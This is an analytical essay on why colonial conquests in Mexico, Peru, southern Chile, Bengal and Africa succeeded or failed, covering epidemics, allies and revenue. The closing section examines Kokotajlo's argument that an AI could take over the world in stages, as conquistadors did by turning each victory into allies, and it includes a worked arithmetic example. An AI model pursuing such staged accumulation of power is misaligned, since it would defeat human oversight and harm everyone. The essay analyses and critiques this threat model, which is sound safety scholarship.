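The idea that few families emigrate to a place where they expect to die within a few years requires much less precise data than the claim about incomes, so it can hold even if Albouy's criticism is right. But it explains where settlers went better than it explains whether they stayed. The economists put mortality at about 78 deaths per 1,000 a year in Algeria, based on French soldiers during the conquest in the 1830s, and at about 9 in New Zealand. A million Europeans lived in Algeria anyway, and politics, rather than disease, drove them out.

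### The crown leaves and the settlers stay

Between 1810 and 1825 the Spanish Crown lost all its colonies on the American mainland, but power passed mostly to creoles, people of Spanish descent who had grown up in the Americas. The naturalist Alexander von Humboldt estimated in the 1820s that white people made up about a fifth of Spanish America's population. Gelderloos's essay *Settler States* calls the breaks with Spain in Argentina and Chile political revolutions rather than social ones, because local elites took over the government without overturning the existing social order.

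Many creoles had supported Spain while they feared an uprising from below more than they resented the Crown. In Mexico, a revolt in 1810 drew tens of thousands of indigenous and mixed-race followers, and its attacks on property frightened wealthy creoles. Agustín de Iturbide, a creole officer, spent years fighting the rebels for Spain. In 1821 he made terms with them, and Mexico became independent under his leadership. Peru abolished the tribute that indigenous people had paid to the Crown, then brought it back under another name in 1826.

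The historians Caroline Elkins and Susan Pedersen, whom Lloyd and colleagues quote, say that settler states of the Neo-Europe type were "born of a dual defeat", of the indigenous people and of the imperial power. Mexico and Peru fit this description less well than Argentina, since most of their people were still indigenous or of mixed descent. In the far south, Spain was defeated before the indigenous people were. The Mapuche had driven Spanish settlers from their land south of the Biobío river around 1600, and Spain never recovered most of it. Chile conquered it by 1883, after becoming independent.

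## How much did population collapse contribute?

Mexico's indigenous majority shrank under Spanish rule, though Spaniards, unlike Europeans in New Zealand, never became a majority. *Pandemics and Economic Resilience in Mexico* cites an estimate by the Berkeley scholars Sherburne Cook and Woodrow Borah that by 1605 central Mexico had no more than 1.37 million indigenous people and perhaps 200,000 white, black and mixed-race people. Cook and Borah put the indigenous population in 1519 at about 25 million.

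By one estimate, the number of people who might have opposed the Spaniards fell by about 95 per cent in 86 years. But other scholars dispute the starting figure, many of the deaths came long after the conquest, and the Spaniards depended on the labour of the people who were dying.

### How many people were there?

Spanish officials made no comprehensive census of Mexico until 1568, so every population figure for 1519 is a calculation from later or indirect records. Cook and Borah used lists of towns' tribute payments. They converted the goods into money, worked out how many households would have paid that much, multiplied by the number of people per household and added those exempt from tribute.

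Each step needed an assumption, and the errors multiply. Suppose a calculation like this gives 10 million, and each of its four conversion factors could be wrong by a factor of 1.25 in either direction. If all four are wrong in the same direction, the true figure could be as low as 4.1 million or as high as 24.4 million. *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying* (Koch, Brierley and colleagues, 2019) reports that one critic, Zambardino, examined Cook and Borah's method and found that it allowed any figure between 2.2 and 28 million.

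Ángel Rosenblat, an Argentine linguist, rejected the early tribute records and estimated the 1519 population at 4.5 million. He used figures that a royal chronicler had compiled before 1570 and assumed that the population had not fallen much by then. According to Book and Sword's *The Population of the Americas in 1492 is Disputed* (2025), the historians McEvedy and Jones sided with him because a low figure fitted better with other parts of the world at a similar level of culture, which is a weak reason. McCaa (1994), in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe*, points out that Rosenblat thought only killing on an incredible scale could have wiped out a much larger population, and so overlooked disease.

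Archaeology supports a figure between these two. William Sanders worked back from the 1568 census to estimate that 1 to 1.2 million people had lived in the Basin of Mexico, the valley around Tenochtitlan. A survey of the valley found 1,636 sites from the Aztec period and 398 from the period before, according to the B. H. Roberts Foundation's *Rebecca Storey discusses the population of Mesoamerica*. An estimate based on the size of the settlements and the density of artefacts was almost the same as the one based on the census. The geographer William Denevan used Sanders's estimates to calculate a population of 11.4 million for all of central Mexico.

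The table gives some of the estimates in McCaa's *Demographic Disaster in Mexico*. The percentages follow from the other two columns.

| Author | Fall | 1519 (millions) | 1595 (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenblat | 22% | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Zambardino | 66–89% | 5–10 | 1.1–1.7 |
| Mendizábal | 71% | 8.2 | 2.4 |
| Cook and Simpson | 71–80% | 10.5 | 2.1–3.0 |
| Cook and Borah | 92–95% | 18–30 | 1.4 |
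| Whitmore (Valley of Mexico only) | 69–96% | 1.3–2.7 | 0.1–0.4 |

Apart from Rosenblat, these scholars agree much more closely on the percentage decline than on the starting population, partly because a large change in the starting figure can have little effect on the percentage. If two million people were left, cutting the starting figure from 20 million to 10 million only reduces the fall from 90 to 80 per cent.

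For Peru and Bolivia, the heart of the Inca empire, Koch and colleagues cite the historian Noble David Cook's estimate of 9 million people at the time of contact, within a range of 3.3 to 14.2 million. Cook considered how many people the land could feed, how many died in epidemics and how fast the population changed between colonial censuses. About 670,000 people were left in 1620, which is 93 per cent below his main estimate and 80 per cent below his lowest.

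Koch and colleagues estimated the population of the Americas in 1492 by adding up 119 published regional estimates in every possible combination. They arrived at 60.5 million people, with the middle half of the results between 44.8 and 78.2 million. Compared with about 6 million people in 1600, that is a fall of 90 per cent. They did not judge the quality of the estimates, so their range mainly shows how far scholars disagree. Their figure for 1600 is much less well supported, because it is based on only five estimates for the whole hemisphere.

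DNA from living people provides a check that does not depend on tribute lists. Geneticists can use the stretches of DNA that people in a group share to estimate the group's effective population size, roughly the number of breeding people needed to account for its genetic variety. *The genomic landscape of Mexican Indigenous populations* (2021) reports a decline in every group between 15 and 30 generations ago. *The Legacy of Infectious Disease Exposure on the Genomic Diversity* (2023), a study of 33 people from southern Mexico, puts the fall at 95 per cent, from 94,100 to 4,800. These studies confirm a severe collapse but can't establish its size, because effective size is not a headcount, and in the second study it peaked about a thousand years ago, long before the Spaniards came.

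### Epidemics and conquests

An epidemic could help the Spaniards seize power only if it struck before or during the conquest. The table's death rates for 1545 and 1576 come from *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico* (Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues, 2002). The range for 1520 is McCaa's, and the Peruvian figures are from Koch and colleagues. *Cocoliztli* means "pestilence" in Nahuatl, the language of the Aztecs.

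| Start | Place and disease | Estimated deaths | Stage of the conquest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1520 | Central Mexico, smallpox | 10–50% | Between Cortés's expulsion and his siege of Tenochtitlan |
| Late 1520s | Inca empire, probably smallpox | 30–50% | Before Pizarro reached Cajamarca |
| 1545 | Mexico, cocoliztli | Up to 80% | 24 years after Tenochtitlan fell |
| 1576 | Mexico, cocoliztli | About 50% of those left | 55 years after Tenochtitlan fell |
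| 1585 | Peru, smallpox and measles | 30–60% | 13 years after Vilcabamba fell |

Acuna-Soto and colleagues also estimate that the three Mexican epidemics together killed 12 to 25 million people. That is possible only if the population in 1519 was well above most estimates, so the percentages are more useful.

If smallpox killed 30 of every 100 people alive in Mexico in 1519, near the middle of McCaa's range, and the later epidemics killed 80 and then 50 per cent of those still alive, 70 people survived the first epidemic, 14 the second and 7 the third. About a third of the deaths came before Tenochtitlan fell, and the rest came a generation or more later. Smallpox caused about a ninth of the deaths if it killed 10 people, and just over half if it killed 50. The calculation leaves out births and smaller epidemics.

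### Smallpox and the seizure of power

Smallpox played no part in Cortés's first entry into Tenochtitlan. It reached the Mexican coast in April or May 1520 with the force that the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest Cortés. It spread slowly inland and did not reach Tenochtitlan until September or October, after the Aztecs had driven the Spaniards out.

Smallpox weakened Tenochtitlan before the siege. In a Nahuatl account that the friar Bernardino de Sahagún collected, people lay covered in pustules, unable to turn over, and many starved because nobody could look after them. Bernal Díaz wrote that the Spaniards entered the nearby city of Texcoco unopposed, partly because many warriors were still too weak to fight.

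The epidemic also disrupted the Aztec succession. Cuitláhuac, who had led the attack that expelled the Spaniards, died after eighty days as ruler. New Aztec rulers usually raided subject towns to establish their authority. His young successor, Cuauhtémoc, had no time to do this, and Cortés won the towns over one by one.

The historian Francis Brooks argues that the outbreak was no worse than those in Europe at the time, and that later writers copied an exaggerated account by a Franciscan friar, Motolinía. McCaa replies that Brooks used a corrupted version of the text. Motolinía wrote that half the people died in some provinces and slightly fewer in others, but a copyist changed this to more than half in most provinces. Independently of Motolinía, a Spanish judge who saw the outbreak begin reported great harm in 1520, and Nahuatl annals treat smallpox as a main event of that year. The evidence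 for a severe epidemic is therefore good, but nobody can give a reliable death rate.

Smallpox also killed Cortés's allies, who made up nearly all of his army. Among the dead was Maxixcatzin, a Tlaxcalan ruler who had persuaded his people to stay loyal after the Spaniards' defeat. If he had died a few months earlier, Tlaxcala might have changed sides. An epidemic that killed equal shares of both coalitions would have left the ratio between them about the same. Cortés gained mostly from the timing of the smallpox epidemic and from the chance to choose successors for the allied rulers who died.

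In Peru, disease may have mattered more to the seizure of power. The epidemic of the late 1520s probably killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his chosen heir. Those two deaths were enough to divide the empire between Atahualpa and Huascar, whose war was just ending when Pizarro arrived. Historians are not certain that the disease was smallpox, and the number of deaths varied greatly by region. One study found an initial population decline of only about 10 per cent on the coast.

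### The later epidemics and permanent rule

When cocoliztli broke out in 1545, the Spaniards had already governed central Mexico for 24 years and put down the western rising of 1541, so the epidemic can't explain their control in those years. It does help explain why nobody expelled them later, when their edge had shrunk and many of their former allies had grievances. A town that had lost most of its men had few soldiers to send to a rebellion and needed the rest to grow food. The Spaniards lost far fewer people. According to *Ancient viral genomes reveal introduction of human pathogenic viruses into Mexico* (2021), the cocoliztli epidemics hit indigenous people hardest, then Africans, and Europeans least.

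In Mexico, then, disease does more to explain why Spanish rule lasted than how it began. Yet invaders could keep control without a population collapse, as the East India Company did in Bengal. Epidemics did not guarantee control either, since the Mapuche also suffered them but kept Spain out of most of their land.

The deaths also emptied land. Koch and colleagues estimate that people stopped using 56 million hectares in the Americas, about the area of France. They looked for evidence in charcoal from 24 sites, since farmers had used fire to clear fields. Burning declined at half the sites in the sixteenth century, but they could link only a quarter of the records to the loss of people. A wetter climate may explain some of the others. In Mexico, officials granted much of the vacant land to Spaniards, who grazed sheep and cattle on it. Indigenous people would have to claim that land back in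 a Spanish court if their population recovered.

Officials also moved survivors from scattered villages into planned towns, a policy known in Mexico as *congregación*. In Peru, Francisco de Toledo, the viceroy who conquered Vilcabamba, resettled more than a million people in the 1570s. His officials could count, tax and police people more easily in towns than in scattered mountain villages, and priests could watch for forbidden worship. Resettlement also took people away from their shrines and strongholds, and left still more land for colonists to claim.

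### Disease or colonial rule?

*The immunogenetic impact of European colonization in the Americas* (Collen, Johar and colleagues, 2022) describes two opposing explanations for the deaths. Under the "virgin soil" hypothesis, indigenous people died because their populations had no previous exposure to the diseases. The "Black Legend" hypothesis, whose name recalls old accounts of Spanish cruelty, treats disease as one of several causes, including killing, forced labour, displacement, hunger and falling birth rates.

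These causes are hard to separate because hungry and exhausted people are more likely to die of an infection. Francisco Ceynos, a royal judge in Mexico for more than thirty years, wrote in 1565 that the population had fallen as much through excessive taxes and mistreatment as through illness. Colonial rule could also slow recovery. A population that loses 30 per cent and then grows by 1 per cent a year needs about 36 years to recover. If men were away at the mines and women were hungry, fewer children would be born and the population might never recover.

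Vågene, Herbig and colleagues (2018) looked for the cause of the 1545 epidemic by testing teeth from 24 people in epidemic graves at Teposcolula-Yucundaa, a Mixtec town in southern Mexico. In ten of them, they found DNA from *Salmonella enterica* Paratyphi C, a bacterium that causes a fever similar to typhoid. It usually spreads through contaminated food and water, and they suggest that forced resettlement helped it spread by disrupting hygiene.

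They found no trace of the bacterium in five people from older graves, but five is too few to show that it was new to Mexico. Researchers have found it in Norwegian remains from about 1200, which is some evidence that it came from Europe. *Salmonella enterica from a soldier from the 1652 siege of Barcelona* (2021) reports the same lineage in a man who died a century after the Mexican epidemic. The method used at Teposcolula-Yucundaa could not detect RNA viruses, such as measles and influenza, so another disease may have been spreading at the same time.

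Acuna-Soto and colleagues had proposed that the cause was a native virus, which rodents carried and drought made worse. A Spanish physician who saw the 1576 epidemic described bleeding from the nose, eyes and mouth, and death within three or four days. Both great epidemics largely spared the coasts, where an imported disease should also have spread. If this explanation is right, Mexico's deadliest epidemic did not come from Europe, and a lack of earlier exposure does not explain it well. Acuna-Soto and colleagues also argue that overwork and poor food under the encomienda made people more vulnerable.

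Those who stress immunity have better evidence from 1520. Tenochtitlan had no encomiendas and no Spanish government when smallpox arrived, yet great numbers died. Almost everyone in Spain caught smallpox in childhood, and survivors were immune for life, but in Mexico adults and children fell ill together, leaving few people to fetch water or prepare food.

McCaa uses figures from a smallpox outbreak among the Hopi of Arizona in 1898–99 to show how much nursing could matter. Of 421 patients who accepted care, 24 (6 per cent) died. In a smaller settlement that refused care, the death rate was 74 per cent. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the gap is very wide.

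It is much less certain that indigenous people had weaker inherited defences. Collen and colleagues note that researchers have not identified gene variants that gave Europeans better protection, and that smallpox and measles kept killing large numbers of Europeans.

The relative importance of the causes probably changed over time. Colonial rule contributed little to the smallpox deaths of 1520, but by the epidemics of 1545 and 1576 people had lived through decades of tribute, forced labour and resettlement. The later collapse was therefore partly a result of Spanish control and also one of the reasons that control lasted.

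### The shortage of labour

Colonists who lived on tribute and labour had good reason to fear the epidemics. Sahagún claimed to have buried 10,000 people in the epidemic that began in 1545. In November 1576 he worried that the latest epidemic would leave no indigenous people, and that there were too few Spaniards to settle the land.

In the model, such a collapse helps an invader only if some of his strength comes from outside the local population. Suppose *D* is 8,000 and *H* is 1,000, of which 600 comes from the local population and 400 from overseas. The invader needs a multiplier above 8. If nine-tenths of the local people die, *D* falls to 800 and the local part of *H* falls to 60. *H* is then 460, and a multiplier of 1.74 is enough. If all 1,000 had come from the local population, *H* would have fallen to 100 and he would still need a multiplier above 8.

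The Caribbean colonies ran short of workers first. Within ten years of Columbus's arrival, Spaniards were raiding nearby islands for slaves. McCaa notes that Cortés's 1519 licence allowed him to explore the mainland, but not conquer it, and to bring back captives to work in Cuba. The labour shortage in the islands was therefore part of the reason he went to Mexico. Colonists also bought enslaved Africans, and slave ships had taken perhaps 100,000 of them to Mexico by 1640.

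On the mainland, the Crown began to ration workers. In 1549 it barred encomienda holders from demanding labour as tribute, though many ignored the ban. Officials in Mexico instead sent workers in rotation to farms, mines and building projects, for low wages, under a system called the *repartimiento*. Peru had a similar draft, the *mita*. Toledo's version took about one in seven adult men from the provinces it covered, or some 13,000 a year, for the silver mines at Potosí. The survivors might therefore have to work more than their parents had. In Mexico, landowners also hired workers directly and kept some through debt, while ranchers needed few workers.

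Among the Spanish, the holders of encomiendas suffered most, because each depended on a particular group of people who were dying. The Crown had other sources of income, and silver shipments from the Americas to Spain peaked in the 1590s, after most of the deaths in Mexico.

### Tropical Africa

In tropical Africa, disease killed the Europeans instead. Many Africans had some resistance to malaria, and those who had survived yellow fever were immune to it, but most newcomers had no protection from either. In 1569 Portugal sent Francisco Barreto with several hundred soldiers to seize the gold mines of Mutapa, inland from Mozambique. The expedition defeated larger forces in the Zambezi valley, but fever killed many of the soldiers, and their horses died too. Barreto died in 1573 without reaching the mines.

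According to the mortality figures that Acemoglu and colleagues used, British soldiers in early nineteenth-century Sierra Leone died at a rate of 483 per 1,000 a year. Without replacements, a garrison of 1,000 would shrink at that rate to 517 men after one year, 267 after two and 138 after three. Even if *m* stayed at 10, *m* × *H* would fall from 10,000 to less than 1,400 in those three years.

For about four centuries, Europeans in West Africa mostly kept to the coast, where they traded for gold and slaves, often with the permission of local rulers. Besides disease, they faced Africans who had iron weapons and bought guns, and some of whose states could field large armies.

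From the 1850s, regular doses of quinine greatly reduced deaths from malaria. Europeans conquered most of Africa between about 1880 and 1914 with machine guns, river steamers and armies of mostly African soldiers. West Africa had few European settlers and no population collapse like Mexico's, and most of its colonies were independent by the end of 1960.

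## Why did the same advantages last in some places and fail in others?

Fever helps explain why Europeans stayed out of inland Africa for so long, but southern Chile had a mild climate and Spain failed there too. In *Power over Peoples*, the historian Daniel Headrick asks why the weapons and methods that won Mexico and Peru did not work in Chile or Africa. Princeton University Press's page for the book gives two reasons. A technology may work only in a particular environment, and the people under attack may find a response to it. A reviewer in the history journal Connections accepts Headrick's broad conclusions, including that winds and currents helped European expansion at sea more than technology did, but calls his map of African empires wrong in almost every detail.

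Horses illustrate both reasons. They gave Pizarro much of his edge in Peru, but they died in the Zambezi valley, and in Chile the Spaniards' enemies learned to ride them.

### The Mapuche before 1598

Pedro de Valdivia led a Spanish expedition from Peru into central Chile in 1540 and took an army south across the Biobío river ten years later. The Mapuche who lived there had already fought off the Incas. Sater and Collier's *A History of Chile 1808–2018* describes their loosely organised communities of extended families, with no cities and none of the treasure that had drawn soldiers to Mexico and Peru.

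At first the Spaniards won easily. Mapuche warfare was partly a ritual, in which men came to battle in large crowds, strikingly dressed, and sought single combat. The Mapuche lost 3,000 men in one battle at Andalién. A few months later, according to Disi Pavlic in *Explaining outcomes of asymmetric conflicts revisited*, Valdivia had 20,000 people working in the gold mines at Quilacoya.

In December 1553 Mapuche warriors killed Valdivia and every Spaniard with him, about fifty men. Their leader, Lautaro, had been Valdivia's servant and knew his horses. The Spaniards killed Lautaro in 1557 and executed another leader, Caupolicán, the following year, but the war went on. No Mapuche leader could order the rest to surrender, so capturing one gained the Spaniards far less than capturing Atahualpa had.

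Disi Pavlic objects that the lack of a central ruler can't fully explain why the Mapuche held off Spain, because most peoples without one did not. The historian Robert Padden has a better version of the argument, which Dillehay quotes in *Reflections on Araucanian/Mapuche Resilience, Independence, and Ethnomorphosis in Colonial (and Present-Day) Chile* (2016). He argued that the Mapuche centralised enough to fight effectively, but not so much that the Spaniards could defeat their government and take it over. Communities chose war leaders and formed regional alliances, and when a leader died they chose another.

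The Mapuche also adapted quickly. According to the Chilean historian Ignacio Molina, as cited by the advocacy website Mapuche Nation, they had several cavalry squadrons by 1568 and a regular cavalry by 1585. The Museo Chileno de Arte Precolombino's *Kawellu cultura ecuestre mapuche* explains that horses ran wild and bred rapidly in Chile's southern forests and on the plains beyond the Andes, where the Mapuche had allies who could supply them with more. The Spaniards therefore could not stop the supply by guarding their own herds.

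The Mapuche also stopped fighting in large masses. They sent small squadrons into battle in relays, laid ambushes and entered Spanish forts in disguise or hidden under haystacks. When the Spaniards burned their crops, they planted small plots in remote valleys, kept more cattle and replaced some of their maize with wheat, which they could harvest sooner. Dillehay writes that their customs discouraged most European goods and ideas, but that the Mapuche adopted horses, wheat and barley at once.

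### Curalaba and the loss of the south

In 1572, Martín García Óñez de Loyola led the party that captured the Inca Túpac Amaru. In December 1598, as governor of Chile, he camped at Curalaba with more than forty officers and posted no sentries. A group of Mapuche attacked the sleeping camp and killed him. A Spanish soldier wrote in 1614 that there were about 150 attackers, who were out to rob supply convoys and happened to see the horses grazing. Other accounts give several hundred.

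A general rising followed, and by March 1604 the Spaniards had lost all seven of their towns south of the Biobío, more than half of their settlements in Chile. Many of their indigenous allies changed sides, and the rebels killed others. Dillehay puts these allies at about 15 per cent of the indigenous population and says that some groups switched sides repeatedly throughout the war. The Spaniards could not turn indigenous groups against one another as Cortés had in Mexico, partly because they treated so many of them as enemies. Disi Pavlic argues that the Spaniards turned almost the whole society against themselves by killing and enslaving both warriors and villagers.

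The Mapuche won despite a population collapse. Sater and Collier think the indigenous population of Chile probably fell by about four-fifths in the sixteenth century, though the evidence is weaker south of the Biobío. A similar fall helped keep Spain in power in Mexico, but Chile had too few Spaniards to take over the empty land, and they needed the survivors to work in their mines.

Spain then paid for a permanent army on the Biobío, which was rare in its American empire. The Crown set aside 82,500 pesos a year in 1600, expecting to need the money for only three years. By 1606 the subsidy had reached 293,000 pesos a year, where it stayed until the end of the century. Paid in full, it would have totaled more than 27 million pesos, but payments often arrived late or short. Unlike the East India Company in Bengal, Spain was using silver sent from Peru to defend a frontier beyond which it could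 collect almost nothing.

Sater and Collier write that Chile was never important enough for Spain to contemplate a full-scale invasion beyond the river. On this account, the Mapuche won without facing Spain's full strength, but Spain's reluctance was partly their achievement. They had made conquest expensive, and their land had too little treasure to repay the cost. The frontier soldiers also had less reason than the king to want peace, since they could sell the people they captured on raids. Philip III legalised the enslavement of Mapuche prisoners in 1608.

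### The treaty of Quillín and the Chilean conquest

In January 1641 the governor of Chile met Mapuche leaders at Quillín to make peace. According to the usual account, found in Americas Quarterly, Spain recognised the Mapuche as an independent people and accepted the Biobío as its southern frontier, and Philip IV ratified the agreement in 1643.

Machuca-Sierra and Gloël (2025), in *El Parlamento de Quilín de 1641*, dispute this. They compared agreements from 1593 to 1647 and found that the chiefs repeatedly accepted obedience to the king and became his vassals, and that no agreement, including Quillín, explicitly recognized Mapuche sovereignty. The agreements are good evidence of what Spanish officials believed they were granting, but not of who governed the land. In 1593 chiefs promised obedience on condition that nobody forced them to work in the gold mines, and five years later the great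 rising began. The Mapuche may also have understood such meetings differently, because they had their own tradition of assemblies for settling disputes.

Whatever the treaty meant in law, Spain still could not tax or settle most of the country beyond the Biobío River. Raids continued, and in 1655 the Mapuche launched a large attack across the river. Trade also grew, and the Mapuche sent cattle, horses and ponchos north in return for metal goods and wine. In 1766 a Mapuche uprising stopped a governor's plan to move them into towns, as Spain had done with people in Mexico and Peru.

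Chile became independent in the early nineteenth century and began moving its forts south in the 1860s. By the 1870s it had about two million people, repeating rifles and telegraph lines, and it could fill occupied land with settlers. Argentina was conquering the plains to the east, where the Mapuche had found horses and refuge. The two armies completed the conquest in 1883, and Chile confined the Mapuche to reservations. The Spaniards had lost their advantage almost three centuries earlier, and the Chileans, like the British in India, won with a new one.

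### The Zambezi expeditions

Portugal's failure on the Zambezi owed more to the environment. In the early 1570s, Francisco Barreto's horses began to die at Sena, a trading settlement on the river. The Portuguese accused Muslim traders of poisoning the horses and killed many of the traders. The horses probably died of a disease that tsetse flies carry. Fever was also killing Barreto's men.

After Barreto died in 1573, his successor, Vasco Fernandes Homem, took a healthier route inland from the port of Sofala. He reached the goldfields of Manica about two years later and found people digging small quantities of gold with great labour. There was no treasure to seize, and the mines yielded too little to pay for an army. He then went up the Zambezi to look for silver and left some 200 men at Chicova, where local people killed them.

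The Portuguese gained more control over Mutapa by intervening in African politics than they had through Barreto's expedition. In 1629 Portuguese settlers and their African followers helped one claimant to the Mutapa throne defeat another, and the winner became Portugal's vassal. But the Portuguese had few settlers and little secure revenue on the plateau, and in 1693 another African ruler, Changamire, drove them off it.

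### Seven cases compared

In the table, the edge ends when opponents have comparable weapons or can effectively counter the invader's tactics. Consolidation runs from the start of the conquest to the end of the last major war of resistance in the territory. Other historians might choose different dates.

| Case | Mechanisms present | How long the edge lasted | Consolidation | How control ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
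| Mexico | Tribute, allies, population collapse; capture of the ruler doubtful | Beyond the fall of the Aztecs in 1521 | 22 years (1519–41) | Creole-led independence, 1821 |
| Peru | Captured ruler, tribute, allies, population collapse | About 4 years, until Manco Inca's rebellion | 40 years (1532–72) | Defeat by independence armies, 1824 |
| Bengal | Captured revenue, Indian soldiers and allies | 10–20 years, before industry renewed it | 7 years (1757–64) | British withdrawal, 1947 |
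| Portuguese ports | Fortresses, customs revenue, some allies | About 10 years on land, up to a century at sea | 11 years at Diu (1535–46) | Loss of ports one by one: Hormuz 1622, Melaka 1641, Diu 1961 |
| New Zealand | Settlers, Māori allies, some population decline | Small from the start, since Māori already had muskets | 32 years (1840–72) | Power passed to the settlers, whose state survives |
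| Algeria | Settlers, taxes, Algerian soldiers | Throughout, in heavy weapons | 41 years (1830–71) | French withdrawal, 1962 |
| Southern Chile | Forts, forced labour, some allies, population collapse | 18–35 years, until the Mapuche had cavalry | Never | Mapuche rising, 1598–1604 |

Princeton University Press puts the Portuguese naval advantage in the Indian Ocean at a century. That figure is generous, because the Portuguese lost at Chaul in 1508.

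### Substitutes and combinations

Revenue and settlers could replace each other because both let an invader build strength locally. The East India Company kept Bengal with few British settlers by using the province's taxes to hire Indian soldiers. New Zealand had no comparable tax base in 1840, but immigrants arrived fast enough to supply both taxpayers and militia. Settlers were not enough to keep Algeria French, because they still needed an army from France.

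An invader could also keep control without a population collapse. Discover's *Biology determines what language you speak* compares Mexico with the Philippines, where Spain also relied on local allies. The Indigenous population collapsed in Mexico but did not collapse in the Philippines, and Spain still ruled the islands from 1565 to 1898, slightly longer than it ruled Mexico. Disease had more effect on what Spanish rule left behind than on how long it lasted, since Spanish replaced local languages much more widely in the Americas.

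Some mechanisms worked only together. A captured ruler was useful where officials and local lords already obeyed him, and a population collapse helped invaders who could draw people or money from elsewhere. Forts needed reinforcements and supplies from outside. In Chile, the inland town of Villarrica held out for about three years but fell in 1602 because no relief could reach it. The town of Valdivia fell in 1599, but Spain reoccupied it in 1645, fortified its harbour, supplied it by sea and held it until 1820, although the Mapuche still controlled the land between it and the Biobío.

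### Months, years and generations

Invaders could seize a ruler in an afternoon, build a timber fort in a month and find allies within months of landing. Gaining control of a tax system could take years, as it did in Bengal. Settlement and population collapse took decades to have their full effect, even in New Zealand and Mexico.

An edge that lasted ten or twenty years was therefore long enough to win allies and revenue, but often too short for settlement or population collapse to have much effect. In Peru the Spaniards used Atahualpa's authority for eight months, then relied on indigenous allies and tribute during the decades in which disease was reducing the population. In southern Chile they had no such ruler to use, and their allies were unreliable. They still held their towns for thirteen years after the Mapuche had a regular cavalry, so the forts and remaining allies did give them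 some time, but the Spaniards did not use it to build a population or an income that could survive a general rising.

### What seven cases cannot show

In six of the seven cases, invaders held at least part of what they took for more than a century. European expeditions in general were far less successful, but people remember the conquests that created empires, and successful conquerors left more records and had descendants who wanted to celebrate them.

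Studying only successful expeditions can mislead. Suppose 100 small expeditions set out, 80 with local allies and 20 without, and one in ten of each group succeeds. Eight of the ten successful expeditions would have had allies, so someone who studied only those ten might conclude that allies improved the odds. Counting the 90 failures as well would show that allies made no difference in this example.

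Many failed conquests are much less famous than Cajamarca. Dyck's review essay on the Spanish conquests includes George Lovell's *Death in the Snow*, about Pedro de Alvarado's attempt to take part of the Inca empire. Alvarado had fought beside Cortés in Mexico. In 1534 he landed in what is now Ecuador with about 500 Spaniards and several thousand indigenous people from Guatemala, many of whom froze to death in the Andes. Rival Spaniards had got there first, and he sold them his ships and went home. Disi Pavlic lists the Chichimeca, Yaqui, Apache and Comanche among peoples whose resistance deserves comparison with that of the Mapuche.

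Seven cases are also too few to separate the effects of five mechanisms. If each mechanism is either present or absent, there are 32 possible combinations, and most of them do not appear in the table. The cases are not independent either. Pizarro may have copied Cortés, and the Spaniards in Chile depended on soldiers and silver from Peru. The comparison can show that a mechanism was unnecessary in a particular place, as population collapse was in Bengal, but it cannot be used to estimate the odds that an invader with a temporary edge will keep what he takes.

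Knowing who won can also distort explanations of the outcome. *Lonkos, Curakas and Zupais*, a study of central Chile, finds that the Picunche, northern neighbours of the Mapuche, resisted the Spaniards fiercely. They lost, and older historians described them as servile and poor fighters. If the Mapuche had lost too, historians might now say they were easy to conquer because they had no central ruler.

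## What do AI researchers infer from these conquests?

Daniel Kokotajlo based his argument about AI on three successful conquests, by Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque. He later became a researcher at OpenAI and now directs the AI Futures Project, according to Lawfare. In 2020 he was responding to a view he had heard from several people who think about AI, including Katja Grace and Paul Christiano. In this view, a new AI would begin in one laboratory with little money and no army. To take over the world, it would need more power than everyone else combined, so it would have to start inside a great power or grow much faster than the rest of the world for a while.

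Kokotajlo's answer amounts to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque each started with a tiny fraction of the people and wealth of the states they attacked.
2. Their weapons, tactics and diplomacy were better than their opponents', but only moderately.
3. They gained power in stages, using the allies and resources from one success to win the next.
4. An AI with a similar advantage over people, or over other AI systems, could also gain power in stages.

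Conclusion: an AI could take over much of the world without first being stronger than everyone else combined.

He adds that the AI might not need new physical technology. Better software for flying drones, aiming missile defences, hacking, analysing intelligence and persuading people might be enough. He claims only that such conquests are occasionally possible. He finds his cases suggestive but says they prove nothing about AI.

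### Winning in stages

In a June 2020 talk, Kokotajlo described military takeover as a diplomatic process. A conqueror has to convince people to obey him, partly by beating his rivals and partly by becoming the claimant everyone expects others to obey. He can start small, because each victory brings allies for the next battle.

As an invented example, suppose an invader has 100 soldiers and a multiplier *m* of 3, which gives him a strength of 300. He faces ten states with a strength of 250 each. Together they have 2,500 and would defeat him, but he can beat any one of them alone. If each defeated state has to give him 50 soldiers, who fight without his multiplier, his strength is 350 after the first victory and 800 after the tenth. He conquers all ten without ever reaching a third of their original combined strength. Any two states would have stopped him if they had joined forces at the start,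 with a combined strength of 500.

Winning this way does not by itself produce lock-in. If the invader now loses his edge, he has 600 and the ten states still have 200 each, so he could put down a revolt by two of them but not by four.

Writers on AI often discuss takeover using the concept of a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in 2014. *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (Sotala, 2016) quotes his definition, which requires an AI to have technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The definition does not require the AI to use its advantage or specify how long its domination would last. Kokotajlo's argument suggests that, if the AI's opponents stay divided, a smaller lead might be enough than the one it would gain from a hard takeoff, a very fast rise to superhuman intelligence.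 People have often assumed that an AI could get far enough ahead only through a hard takeoff.

The argument also depends on how large the conquerors' edge was. One critic replied that Indigenous American armies were thousands of years behind those of Europe and Asia in military technology, which would make the Spanish edge overwhelming. Kokotajlo said in his talk that many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good, and that Cortés's men were nearly destroyed several times. But horses and steel swords were hard for the Spaniards' opponents to match. If the edge was larger than Kokotajlo thinks, an AI would need a larger edge too.

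He also doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training could have conquered Mexico. He therefore attributes much of the Spaniards' success to their earlier experience invading the Canary Islands and the Caribbean, though he calls this a guess. The local warriors might also have failed because neighbouring cities knew one another's ambitions and would have united against a local army that kept winning. Tlaxcala, however, could hope that the Spaniards would be useful to it and then leave.

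### Disease, costs and selected cases

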